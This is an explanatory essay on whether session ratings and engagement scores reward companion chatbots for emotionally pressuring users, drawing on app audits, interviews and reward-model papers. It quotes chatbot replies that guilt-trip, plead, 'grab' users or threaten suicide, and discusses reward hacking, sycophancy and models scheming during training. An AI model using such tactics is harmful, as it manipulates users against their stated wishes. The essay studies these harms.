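# Emotional pressure by chatbots within a session, and whether ratings and engagement scores reward it

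## What emotional pressure looks like and how chatbot sessions are scored

A chatbot applies emotional pressure when it uses guilt, pleading, curiosity, fear of missing out or affection to override what a user has said they want to do. This is easiest to see when the user wants to stop talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had people chat for fifteen minutes with a bot named Jessie and then send a goodbye such as "I'm going to head off now". Some got the reply "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" Others got "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day."

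The second reply is an example of warmth, which here means friendly or caring expression that doesn't make the user's choice harder, including the choice to leave. After the first reply, the user has to turn down a plea to leave. The researchers took that plea from a commercial companion app, a product built around a continuing relationship with a chatbot character (Replika, Character.ai and Chai are well-known examples).

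Both exchanges occur in a single session, which is one continuous conversation from the opening message to the exit. Companies score sessions and use the scores to train chatbots and choose between versions. The main dispute is whether the first reply gets higher scores than the second.

### Six ways to answer a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested how six popular companion apps respond to a goodbye. A language model played the user and sent a stock farewell after four rounds of small talk. The researchers collected 200 replies per app, and two of them read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. Manipulative replies made up over a third of the replies from five of the apps. Most of the examples below are from the study, as reprinted in Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025), but the example of ignoring the farewell is invented for illustration.

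| Tactic | What the reply does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Makes the user feel they are leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" |
| Fear of missing out (FOMO) | Holds out a benefit or reward for staying | "By the way I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that the user's leaving hurts the chatbot | "Please don't leave, I need you!" |
| Pressure to respond | Puts questions to the user that seem to demand an answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" |
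| Ignoring the farewell | Carries on as if the user had not said goodbye | The user signs off from a chat about films, and the reply asks about another film |
| Physical or coercive restraint | Suggests the user cannot leave without the chatbot's permission | The character grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." |

"Emotional neglect" is a confusing name for a tactic in which the chatbot poses as the neglected party. Ignoring the farewell fits the word "emotional" poorly, because it need not appeal to any feeling. The FOMO hook can be polite. The version in the experiment was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", which a friend might easily say at the door.

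### Why the goodbye matters

Many people say goodbye to chatbots before they leave, even though they don't have to. De Freitas and colleagues searched old chat logs for sixty common parting phrases and found at least one in about 12% of conversations on Flourish, a wellbeing companion, and 23% of those on Cleverbot, a much older chatbot. Among the longest conversations, more than half contained one.

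Sociolinguists have long treated the end of a conversation as a delicate moment, when people want to leave but feel they should be polite. People seem to be polite to chatbots in the same way. One participant, whose bot had just "grabbed" them by the arm, offered to come back later, "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Another, whose bot said it feared being left alone again, answered "You take care of yourself too". Pleading replies exploit the fact that closing the window in the middle of a plea feels rude.

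A goodbye is also useful information for the company. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that the user has "provided a voluntary signal" that they are about to leave, and that a company whose app earns money from engagement will be tempted to act on it. The signal is just as useful to anyone checking the chatbot's behaviour, because they can compare the reply with the user's recorded wish to leave.

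### Pressure in the middle of a session

Earlier in a conversation there is usually no such record, and the cases are less clear. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed sixteen young adults who had had romantic relationships with AI companions, thirteen of whom also took part in a diary study based on excerpts from their chats. One man told his companion that he was tired of studying. The companion's reply expressed worry that once his life improved "you'll stop talking to me altogether", and he immediately began to reassure it. A woman said her companion asked her repeatedly every morning whether she really loved him. Another man said he felt better, which could have been a natural place to stop, but his companion replied with a string of new questions and "I've got all the time for you."

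In the harshest case in Chen and Hiniker's study, a companion chatbot told a user who was trying to end the relationship, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself". At the mild end, a companion would send a student off to school with a cheerful goodbye and add that it wanted to hear that night how everything went. This is arguably pressure too, because he left with a small obligation to return, even though leaving was as easy as before. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly among people who had posted publicly about their relationships, and participants chose which excerpts to share, so the study is good evidence that companions send such messages but doesn't show how often.

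*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) lists "excessive flattery", meaning exaggerated praise or empathy that builds rapport without cause, alongside "simulated intimacy" and "interaction padding" (long answers and needless follow-up questions that prolong a chat). Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of the truth, is closely related. A chatbot can do any of these without overriding a user's stated wish, so under the definition used here they count as emotional pressure only when they override one, for instance when a chatbot responds with a burst of affection to a user who has just said they need to sleep.

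*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, includes guidance on "ease of exit". It advises designers to let conversations end naturally and make sure the chatbot shows no jealousy, neediness or distress when a user leaves.

### Older tricks with buttons

Websites were shaming people who tried to say no long before chatbots did. "Confirm-shaming" means wording an opt-out button so that clicking it is embarrassing, as in "No, I like paying full price". It is an example of what designers call a dark pattern, an interface that misleads or pushes users into things they would not otherwise do. Other dark patterns include hidden opt-outs and accounts that users can delete only from a desktop browser.

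Research on these older patterns gives some idea of what to expect from chatbots. One audit that Shi and colleagues review found thousands of dark patterns across roughly 11,000 shopping sites. In an experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz, subtle dark patterns more than doubled sign-ups to a dubious service, often without people noticing, while aggressive ones provoked a backlash.

Shi and colleagues treat flattery and simulated intimacy as similar to confirm-shaming, except that they get their result through pleasant feelings. The comparison is a good one, but chatbots differ in two ways. A confirm-shaming button is the same for everyone, whereas a chatbot's reply can draw on whatever the user has just confided. Someone also wrote the button's text, while a chatbot's pleading reply may have emerged from training without anyone having asked for it.

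### How a session gets a score

A session score is any number computed from one session and used to train, select or compare chatbots. There are four common sources.

The simplest score is the user's own rating, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a row of stars. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017) describes an entry in Amazon's Alexa Prize, a contest for conversational bots, that was trained on the score users gave at the end of a whole conversation. Rating was optional, and the team threw out every conversation without a score, which they acknowledged biased the result. Low response is still a problem. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot leave a heart on about one reply in a thousand.

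Companies also pay people to judge chatbot replies. In the usual task, as Lambert (2025) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a rater reads two replies to the same prompt and marks which is better and by how much. The rater follows written instructions and is often not the person the reply was meant for. Such a rater can read "I need you!" without being in a conversation they have to get out of.

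Then there are engagement measures, which companies read off behaviour without asking anyone anything. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, set out the ones used at Chai, a companion app:

- mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends per session
- retry rate, the share of replies that users ask the chatbot to generate again
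- retention, the share of new users who are active on, say, the thirtieth day after their first conversation

Retention is measured across many sessions, so it is not a score for a single session. But companies often care most about raising it, and ratings and engagement scores are quicker stand-ins for it.

Finally, another language model can grade replies against written criteria. This is cheap, and Lambert says it became reliable with models at about GPT-4's level. The grading model will check for emotional pressure only if its instructions or training lead it to.

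Longer sessions don't always get higher ratings. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) reports that ratings of an Alexa Prize bot rose with the number of turns up to a point and then fell, possibly because users had run through the bot's material. A message count alone doesn't show whether a long session was good or the user had trouble getting out of it.

### From score to training

Meta's work with hearts shows how a click turns into behaviour. In outline, Han and colleagues did the following:

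1. They collected a million of the chatbot's replies, each with the conversation before it, and labelled each one 1 if the user had left a heart and 0 if not. They oversampled the hearts to make up a tenth of the set.
2. On this data they trained a reward model, a second and smaller model that reads a conversation and a reply and estimates the probability of a heart.
3. They had the chatbot write four candidate replies to each prompt, and the reward model scored them.
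4. They used the best-scoring reply to update the chatbot, so that it would produce more like it, and repeated this for about 10,000 steps.

Steps 3 and 4 are a form of reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make highly scored behaviour more likely. Two more reward models, for helpfulness and safety, influenced the chatbot's training at the same time.

A score can also shape what users see without any update to the chatbot. Chai's system generated four replies, scored them and showed the user the highest-scoring one, a method known as best-of-N. Companies also use scores to choose between versions of a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that before a release, the company tries a new version on a small group of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

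A reply's score depends heavily on the choice of label. Chai's researchers used a continuation label, which marks a reply as good if the user keeps talking after it. In their notation, a reply $r_i$ gets $y_i = 1$ if the user sends at least $K$ more messages, and in the simplest case $K = 1$. In that case, if a user says goodbye and the chatbot answers "Goodbye and take care", the user leaves and the reply gets a 0. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" gets a 1 when the user responds "Sure what is it?", and so does a reply that draws an angry "You can't stop me".

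Meta's hearts rewarded ending conversations, while the other signal rewarded keeping people in them. People tend to leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and at the strongest setting the trained chatbot began signing off for no reason with lines like "bye, sending love!". It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Knowing only that a chatbot was trained on user feedback is therefore not enough to predict much about its behavior.

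### Myopic training

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a sum of present and future rewards,

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Myopic training cuts the sum short, so that only reward from the current reply or session counts. With $\gamma = 0$ only the first term is left.

Some safety researchers like this because it removes the reward for setting things up in advance. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests that its later code would pass. It did not learn to do this with their myopic method, which adds an overseer's estimate of how useful each step will prove. *Scheming AIs* (2023) addresses a larger worry, that models which want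 reward beyond the current training episode might play along with training now to gain power later. It distinguishes these from models that want reward only within the episode.

Training a companion chatbot myopically removes the reward for making a user dependent tonight so that they come back tomorrow. But a plea when the user says goodbye can be rewarded in the very next message, so shortening the horizon doesn't remove the incentive to make one. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method cannot fix bad behaviour that is rewarded in one step, such as sycophancy, and that an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval remains. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) likewise concludes that the choice of horizon is "no panacea" for removing incentives to influence users.

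"Myopic" can mean that a chatbot is scored on one reply or on one session, and the difference matters. If the whole session counts, the chatbot can still raise its score by building up a user's attachment in the first ten minutes and using it to pressure them at the end.

### Three views and four questions

De Freitas and colleagues leave open where the pleading comes from, but name optimisation, developers' prompts and side effects of fine-tuning as possible sources.

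One view is that the pressure comes from how sessions are scored. If companies reward each session for its length or for the user's reaction, replies that keep people from leaving will win out, whether or not anyone intended it. A second view is that the pressure comes from personas and training text. Chai tuned its chatbot on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland, and characters in novels beg each other to stay. The companion that threatened suicide was playing a character whom another user had based on a mentally ill figure from a book. A third view is that the worry is exaggerated, because users want most of the affection that chatbots express, and that companies and regulators should leave it alone. Supporters of this view can cite a 21-day trial, listed in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), whose follow-up found word games more habit-forming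 than an AI companion.

The first two views are compatible, since a persona could supply the pleading lines and a score could then keep them. What separates the three in practice is a set of four questions:

- Do the tactics raise engagement and ratings? If they raise neither, scoring has nothing to select. If they raise engagement alone, the choice of score becomes the main issue.
- Does training on user feedback teach the tactics to a chatbot that did not already use them? The first view needs a yes.
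- Can a rater tell the tactics from warmth? If not, any attempt to penalise them will take away some of the affection that the third view wants to protect.
- Where do laws draw the line between the two, and could a company tell which side a given reply falls on?

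## The case that scoring each session selects for emotional pressure

A company can end up with a chatbot that pleads with users to stay, even if nobody asked for or wrote such pleas. The model chooses its words partly at random, so it might answer "I'm going to bed now" with "Sleep well!" on one try and "Already? I was just getting started" on the next. If replies that pressure the user keep even a few people talking who would otherwise have left, any score that counts messages or minutes goes up. Training then makes the model produce replies that led to high scores more often. After enough rounds, the chatbot pleads often, though perhaps nobody at the company has read those replies.

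Meta's training on hearts shows the same mechanism with a harmless phrase. Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. As they put more weight on predicted hearts, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and then to 2.8%, about four times the original rate, though nobody had told the model to say goodbye more. The argument is that if the score were session length, pleas to stay would score better than the average message and would spread in the same way.

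### Chai's reward model

The best-documented case of training for session length comes from the company Chai, whose method Irvine and colleagues described in 2023. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. That is tiny by today's standards, so the paper is mostly of historical interest, but it gives the formulas and the results of live tests on users, which companion chatbot companies rarely publish.

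The researchers wanted to avoid paying people to rank replies. Ranking is slow and expensive, and they thought annotators would struggle to judge how engaging a reply was. Their alternative rested on a simple assumption, that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and come back more often. So their main measure was mean conversation length. For $M$ sessions with $n_1, n_2, \dots, n_M$ exchanges, it is

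$$\mathrm{MCL} = \frac{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_M}{M}$$

A few very long conversations made the average unstable (about one in a thousand ran past 5,000 messages), so the researchers counted only conversations of up to 100 messages.

This measure grades a whole chatbot. To train a reward model, they needed a grade for each reply, and for this they used the continuation label. In a session with $N$ replies it works out as

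$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i \le N-K \\ 0 & \text{if } i > N-K \end{cases}$$

The idea is that the last replies failed to hold the user's interest. An undated blog post by Chai Research lists the signs of a bad response, and the first is that the model sent "a message which resulted in the end of a conversation".

The reward model was a version of GPT-2, an older and smaller language model. It read the recent conversation along with a candidate reply $r_i$ and estimated the probability that the reply would earn a 1:

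$$R(r_i) = P(y_i = 1 \mid r_i, u_{1:i}, r_{1:i-1})$$

The $u$ terms are the user's messages so far and the other $r$ terms are the chatbot's earlier replies. With $K=1$, this is simply the probability that the user will answer. Best-of-N selection then sent the highest-scoring reply from the set $S$ of four candidates:

$$r_i = \underset{r \in S}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; R(r)$$

The training data must have contained many goodbyes, although nothing in this procedure mentions them. Chai had 6 million ends of conversation a day to draw on, according to its blog post. If Chai's users say goodbye about as often as Flourish's did, roughly 700,000 of those conversations would include a farewell.

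### What the live tests found

Irvine and colleagues gave some users the chatbot with the reward model and others the same chatbot without it. They usually tracked conversation length for twelve hours. They then ran a thirty-day retention test on versions that beat the previous best, with at least 10,000 new users in each group.

The paper's abstract reports that conversation length rose by up to 70%, and that this "translates to" a rise of more than 30% in retention. The largest gain among the individual experiments is about 54%, for a chatbot with different fine-tuning. The 30% comes from a test in which conversations grew by only 17%, so readers shouldn't take the two headline numbers as cause and effect. That test compared three reward models, each with a different target:

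| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new version of the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The continuation label produced the longest conversations and the smallest gain in retention. A reward model that only steered away from replies people would regenerate hardly lengthened conversations, yet it increased retention twice as much. Apparently, some of the extra conversation the continuation label produced didn't make people want to return. Irvine and colleagues didn't look at farewells, so we can't tell whether reluctant exits account for any of it.

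Predicting both events gave the highest retention, and the company's blog post presents this joint target as the best. But each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so it isn't clear that adding the continuation label to the retry label helped.

Star ratings were a weak way to lengthen conversations. Chai asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and 84% of the ratings were four stars. Reward models that predicted whether a reply would get at least two stars, or at least three, lengthened conversations by 9 or 10%. A model that predicted whether a reply would get four stars lengthened them by 1.2%, with a margin of error twice that size. Avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than finding replies that users loved.

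The continuation label did much better. Every tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a tenfold increase in the reward model's size added about 5. Every session ends, so examples of people leaving are free to collect. A company that wants longer sessions therefore has an obvious reason to prefer this label to asking users what they think.

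### A good goodbye counts as a failure

A plain goodbye works when the user can leave without answering it. With $K=1$, that goodbye gets the same 0 as a reply that bored or insulted someone into quitting. This follows from the definition of the label and requires no assumptions about users.

Chai's researchers found that $K=2$ worked somewhat better than $K=1$ and used it in later tests. With $K=2$, the problem extends back one more reply. If a user mentions being exhausted, the chatbot suggests going to bed, and the user writes "you're right, night", both the suggestion and the chatbot's goodbye count as failures. But a weak hook that draws a single "what is it?" before the user leaves also gets a 0, so the label favours hooks that lead to a longer exchange.

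Goodbyes score much better under the retry label. Any reply that the user doesn't regenerate gets a 1, and few people will ask for a better version of "sleep well" as they leave. A plea to stay will probably get a 1 too, since a user who wants to leave is more likely to close the app than to press the retry button, but it gains no advantage over the goodbye. The joint target removes this neutrality because a reply has to pass both tests to get a 1, and the plain goodbye fails the continuation test.

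The system compares candidate replies to the same message, so a hook gains an advantage only if the reward model scores it higher than the others. If users leave whatever the chatbot answers, all the candidates score about equally badly, and the low label doesn't by itself make the chatbot plead.

### A worked example

The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose that a plain goodbye draws another message from the user 10% of the time and a FOMO hook draws one 50% of the time, and that the reward model has learned this accurately. A user writes "I'm off to bed" and the chatbot drafts four replies:

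| Candidate | Kind of reply | Score $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| "Goodnight, sleep well!" | Plain goodbye | 0.10 |
| "Take care, I enjoyed this." | Plain goodbye | 0.10 |
| "Wait, there's something I never told you." | FOMO hook | 0.50 |
| "Sweet dreams!" | Plain goodbye | 0.10 |

The system sends the hook, so the user never sees the other three drafts, all of which were good. The size of the gap in scores doesn't matter here either, since a hook that scored 0.11 would also have been sent.

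Now suppose that each draft has a 10% chance of being a hook. The chance that at least one of the four is a hook is

$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$$

So users see a hook after about a third of their goodbyes, although the chatbot itself has not changed and still writes one only a tenth of the time. With sixteen drafts the figure would be 81%. (Irvine and colleagues did try sixteen, which lengthened conversations by a further 14%, but they kept to four because of the cost and the delay.)

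Without the reward model, the share of goodbyes that draw another message is $0.9 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.50 = 14\%$. With it, the share rises to $0.66 \times 0.10 + 0.34 \times 0.50$, or about 24%, which would look like a product improvement on a company's dashboard.

The effect compounds if the company then trains its next model to imitate the replies that it sent. In the simplest case the new model copies them perfectly, and the company repeats the whole process $k$ times with four drafts each time. If $p$ is the original share of hooks among the drafts, the new share is

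$$1 - (1-p)^{4^k}$$

If one draft in a hundred starts with a hook, the share rises to 4%, 15%, 47% and then 92% over four rounds. Real training would be slower, because companies mix in other data and often penalise a model for drifting too far from its starting point, as Han and colleagues did. Chai's 2023 system only chose among drafts and didn't change the chatbot's weights. Chai's researchers next planned a loop of this general kind, which would fine-tune the chatbot and the reward model in turn on the latest conversations.

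### Why a short horizon leaves the argument standing

Myopic training would not change the result of the worked example, because the hook gets its 0.50 from the next message. Chai's system with $K=1$ was already about as myopic as possible, because it scored each reply by whether one more message followed.

Experiments with simulated users also support this. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots in conversations of one or two turns, and the chatbots still learned harmful ways to get good feedback. The researchers suggest that maximising short-term outcomes may itself encourage "greedy forms of gaming", since a user can give a reply a thumbs-up long before its bad effects appear.

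Scoring over a longer period might even help. If pleading annoys people enough that they don't come back, a score that included the next week's visits would penalize it, while a score for a single session would not. Chai's results are at least consistent with this, because the label that lengthened conversations most did least for retention. But if pleading makes people attached and brings them back, a longer-term score would reward it once for its effect within the session and again for the return visits. Myopic training avoids rewarding pleading for return visits, but it also fails to penalize pleading that drives people away. In both cases, it leaves what the chatbot gains within the session unchanged.

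### What companies have published since

Chai continued to measure engagement after 2023. Its 2024 paper *Blending Is All You Need*, on combining smaller models, defines engagement as the average time spent per visiting user. A user counts as engaged at a given moment if they interact with the app shortly before or after that moment. This measure counts five minutes spent trying to get away from a clingy character the same as five minutes spent enjoying a story.

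Chai Research states its aims openly on its website. *Applied Research* lists reward models and rejection sampling among the company's methods, and says that making the AI better increases "metrics such as monetization and engagement". *AI Post Training* announces a large reinforcement learning effort on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, using ten times as much computing power as before. It also lists a talk by a company researcher on developing models "optimizing for user retention". If the company now trains for user retention, that target is broader than the continuation label and could in principle penalize replies that drive people away.

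Training for engagement may also change ordinary replies. *Blurring Reality*, a sponsored podcast episode with Chai's founder and two of its engineers, includes "attention hacking" among its themes. According to VoiceRank's summary of the episode, they discuss what happens when an AI trained for engagement starts ending every message with a question. The selection argument would predict this, since a question makes an answer more likely. With Meta's hearts, by contrast, follow-up questions fell by half. But the podcast evidence comes from a summary of a conversation and includes no figures.

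Another team at Meta, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), gives much more detail in *CharacterFlywheel*, which describes fifteen versions of a model for the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's stated goal was to improve engagement. They measured its breadth, which is how much of a week-long test the average user was active in, and its depth, which is how much people used the characters if they used them at all. Of the eight versions they released after the public launch in July 2024, seven did better than the version before, by as much as 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

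The main reward in this system came from trained annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. The team also trained a model to predict whether a user would send another message within ten minutes, which is very close to Chai's continuation label, and used its predictions as an extra score when choosing which candidate replies to train on. They did not use it directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, because models trained on user signals proved too easy to game. One reason they give is that people tend to leave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common.

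Their reinforcement learning was also myopic. It took a fixed piece of conversation and optimised only the next reply.

The reward model scored the twelfth version's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on user conversations, an unusually high figure, yet depth of engagement fell by 2.9% and the chatbot used far too many emojis. Because of this, the team now treats any figure above 65% as a warning. This is a sensible defence against a chatbot that scores well on the reward model without engaging users, but it offers no protection against a tactic that does keep people talking, because that tactic helps meet an engagement target.

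### What has to be true for the argument to work

Scoring each session selects for emotional pressure only if pressure appears among the candidate replies, it raises the score in use, and nothing else in the system penalises it enough to cancel the gain. These conditions are easier to meet than they might look, but in some products at least one of them fails.

Best-of-N can select a plea only if the model generates one. This hardly limits a companion app whose model has learned from novels, but it may limit a general assistant. In 2026 people complained that OpenAI's GPT-5 models ended their answers with teasers, and some blamed reinforcement learning. The post *engagement bait is probably a system prompt phenomenon* reports 450 runs of a question known to draw these teasers, "How can I rake my yard?" The runs had no system prompt (the instructions a developer places before a conversation),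 and none of the answers contained a teaser. This is decent evidence that the teasers depended on those instructions. Training could still have contributed by making the models quick to produce teasers when the instructions hinted at them.

When a habit grows during training, the score may not be the cause. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from their reward model so that emojis couldn't raise the score, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Pleading could increase in the same way, especially in long chats with a character who already pleads.

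Whether pressure raises the score depends on the score. The Harvard Gazette reports that manipulative farewells sometimes increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14-fold, which a continuation label would easily pick up. Saying goodbye had the advantage in hearts. Earlier in a session, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. It was more than 50% longer after messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience.

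Those are correlations from the logs of unusually heavy users, and people in a romantic mood may talk for longer anyway. This matters less for the selection argument, because a reward model trained on continuation learns which replies tend to come before more conversation, whatever the reason. It could push a chatbot towards declarations of love even if they had no effect on how long people stayed. A live test would then show no benefit, however, and the company might drop the change.

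Penalties are the condition that a company controls most directly. Nie and colleagues list the main qualities they tracked from version to version, including preachy tone, needless refusals, emojis and walls of text. Nothing on the list covers guilt-tripping a user who says goodbye. OpenAI's testing had a similar gap in 2025, when the company released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. RLHF Book's *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation* recounts that a reward based on thumbs-up ratings overpowered the main rewards in training. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but no pre-release test measured sycophancy.

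A penalty that misses some hooks can lead the next model to write more of the kind it misses. In the invented example, where one draft in ten is a hook, suppose the company adds a detector that catches 60% of hooks and marks them down so far that they always lose to a plain goodbye. The other 40%, or 4% of all drafts, still score 0.50. The chance that at least one of them is among the four drafts is $1 - 0.96^4$, or about 15%. Users now see less than half as many hooks as before, but still more than the chatbot would have sent with no reward model. Nearly all of the hooks that reach them are ones the detector can't recognise, and if the company trains its next model on the replies it sent, the model will learn to write those hooks.

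## The case that personas and training text produce the pressure

A chatbot can beg a user to stay even if no score ever rewarded begging. Language models learn by predicting the next word in a vast amount of text, including romance novels, fan fiction, film scripts and online role-play. When one lover in such a text announces that they are leaving, the other usually asks why, cries or blocks the door, because a friendly goodbye would end the scene. A model that plays a lover will tend to continue the scene in the same way.

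On this view, chatbots learn emotionally pressuring lines from training text, and the persona, which is the character a chatbot plays, determines which of those lines it uses. The persona is usually based on a written description, which may come from a user who invents characters or a developer who writes the system prompt. The company then decides whether to allow the resulting behavior. Training on session scores might make the pleading more frequent, but the chatbot would still be clingy without it.

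If personas are the main cause, the same model should plead with users to stay when it plays a jealous girlfriend and let them leave when it plays a librarian, whatever score the company uses. Pressure caused mainly by scores should instead grow with each round of training and appear in characters whose descriptions don't call for it. The teasers people noticed in GPT-5's answers fit the persona view, since none appeared in 450 runs without a system prompt.

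### Lines from fiction

The formatting of some replies shows that they came from online role-play. When a companion app answers a goodbye with "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave", it puts the words between asterisks, which is how role-players mark an action. Training for longer sessions could make such replies more common, but it's hard to see how it could have produced the asterisk convention.

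Chen and Hiniker quote a companion running on ChatGPT that narrated itself in the third person, as a novel would: "her face lights up with a proud smile". The same companion expressed worry that its user would stop talking to it once his life improved. Five of the sixteen participants named only general assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek) as their partners. OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as a girlfriend, so the neediness probably came from the role it was playing. This doesn't fully rule out ratings as a cause, because OpenAI also uses ratings from its users.

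The companion that threatened suicide is a good example of a chatbot acting out a persona. His user didn't know the book he came from, and at first he seemed like a gentleman. Later he told her that she looked like an idiot and ordered her to change her dress before a party. Another participant told her companion that she disliked how he turned every topic to sex, and he argued that sexuality was part of his nature. The persona view predicts that a companion will stay in character against the user's wishes, although a continuation label would also have counted their argument as a success.

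Imitation can't explain everything in these interviews. One woman got messages on her phone while she was visiting her boyfriend, including "I could be better." A jealous character might well write that, but developers had to build the feature that lets characters send notifications. Another woman's companion would angrily block her during arguments. Winning him back used up her free messages for the day, and then she had to pay for more.

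Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to hold on to users. They inferred this from the chats and interviews, without seeing any company's prompts or code, so a needy reply in their data could be deliberate or a by-product that nobody at the company had noticed.

### The six-app audit

De Freitas and colleagues' audit of six companion apps gives the best figures for comparing products. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, with instructions to chat casually and keep asking follow-up questions. The researchers used a new account or a fresh conversation each time so that the app couldn't draw on earlier chats.

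The two authors who sorted the replies agreed almost perfectly, with agreement scores from 0.91 to 1 (complete agreement), and counted only replies they sorted the same way.

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Rate | How the researchers started conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% | With popular characters shown on screen |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% | With popular characters shown on screen |
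| Replika | 62 | 31% | With a new profile each time |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% | With popular characters shown on screen |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% | Automatically, through the company's API |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% | Automatically, through the company's API |

De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that the overall rate was "much, much larger than any of us had anticipated". The headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. The figure was 43% in an earlier version of the paper, and the phrase "nearly half" remains in the current version's closing discussion. The abstract's description of the data as "1,200 real farewells" is misleading because a language model played every user, although the apps and their replies were real.

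The manipulative replies broke down as follows:

- premature exit: 34.2%
- emotional neglect: 21.1%
- pressure to respond: 19.8%
- fear of missing out: 15.5%
- physical or coercive restraint: 13.4%
- ignoring the farewell: 3.2%

These add up to 107% because some replies used more than one tactic.

Premature-exit replies, such as "You're leaving already?", are the largest group and the most debatable. That is a fairly natural thing to say to someone who has asked several friendly questions and then leaves after four messages. Real users say goodbye more often in long conversations, where the same reply would be odder. Excluding replies whose only fault was premature exit would cut the rate for the five apps from 37% to roughly a quarter, which is still a lot of replies that plead, bait, restrain or otherwise press a user who wants to go.

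### What the audit shows about causes

De Freitas and colleagues argue that pressure after only four exchanges must be part of the apps' default behavior. This seems right, because the chatbots had no time to learn what worked on a particular user and there was no long relationship to protect. But a default can come from a persona or from months of training on session scores, and the finding doesn't rule out either.

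The mix of tactics is more informative. The researchers' later experiment compared five tactics with a plain goodbye. Premature exit and emotional neglect, the two most common in the apps, prolonged conversations least. The FOMO hook prolonged them most, yet it appeared in fewer than one in six of the manipulative replies. If session scores had shaped the replies, the FOMO hook would probably be more common and the other two tactics less common.

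Defenders of the selection argument can reply that all five tactics beat a plain goodbye, so all five could spread, and that selection can work only on the replies a model drafts. If drafts with wounded lovers start out much more common than drafts with hooks, they can remain more common for a long time. But this reply concedes much of the persona view, because something other than the score then determines what kind of pressure users meet. The mix of tactics also mostly reflects two apps, PolyBuzz and Talkie, which produced 62% of the manipulative replies.

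Chai's result may also count against the selection argument, though it has other possible explanations. Chai had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps, even though it had developed a reward model for keeping users talking. But the paper on that model came out two years before the audit, and it isn't clear from the audit which system Chai was running by then. The other four companies may train for engagement just as hard without publishing anything about it. The researchers' description of their method also doesn't specify which characters they talked to on Chai, and a few mild ones would be enough to lower the rate.

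The selection argument depends on whether the reward model makes Chai's chatbot plead more than it otherwise would. The 13.5% rate doesn't show this, because the rate without the reward model could be, say, 5% or 20%. Comparing Chai with Talkie can't settle it either, because the two apps differ in their models, characters and customers as well as in their scores. Chai's low rate is therefore weak evidence for the persona view, but it is a reason not to assume that the company with the best-documented engagement training has the clingiest chatbots.

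Flourish shows that a companion can do without emotional pressure. It used none in 200 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, still far below the others. Its underlying model presumably learned from much the same kinds of text as the other companions' models, so training text alone doesn't make a companion plead. Flourish presents itself as a "wellness buddy", a persona that doesn't call for clinginess.

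But Flourish also differs from the others in how it makes money. It belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. At the time of the audit, it had no advertising and was the only one of the six apps without paid extras. De Freitas and colleagues included it because they expected it not to pressure users. Its persona and its incentives both favor letting people leave, so one app isn't enough to tell which matters more.

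An experiment could separate the effect of personas and training text from the effect of training on user feedback. Researchers would take a model that had never been trained on user feedback, have it play a range of characters, and count how often it pleads with a simulated user who says goodnight. Then they would train the same model on whether users continued the conversation and repeat the test with the same characters. The audit compared finished products, and De Freitas and colleagues list as open questions where the behaviour comes from and whether the designers know how common it is.

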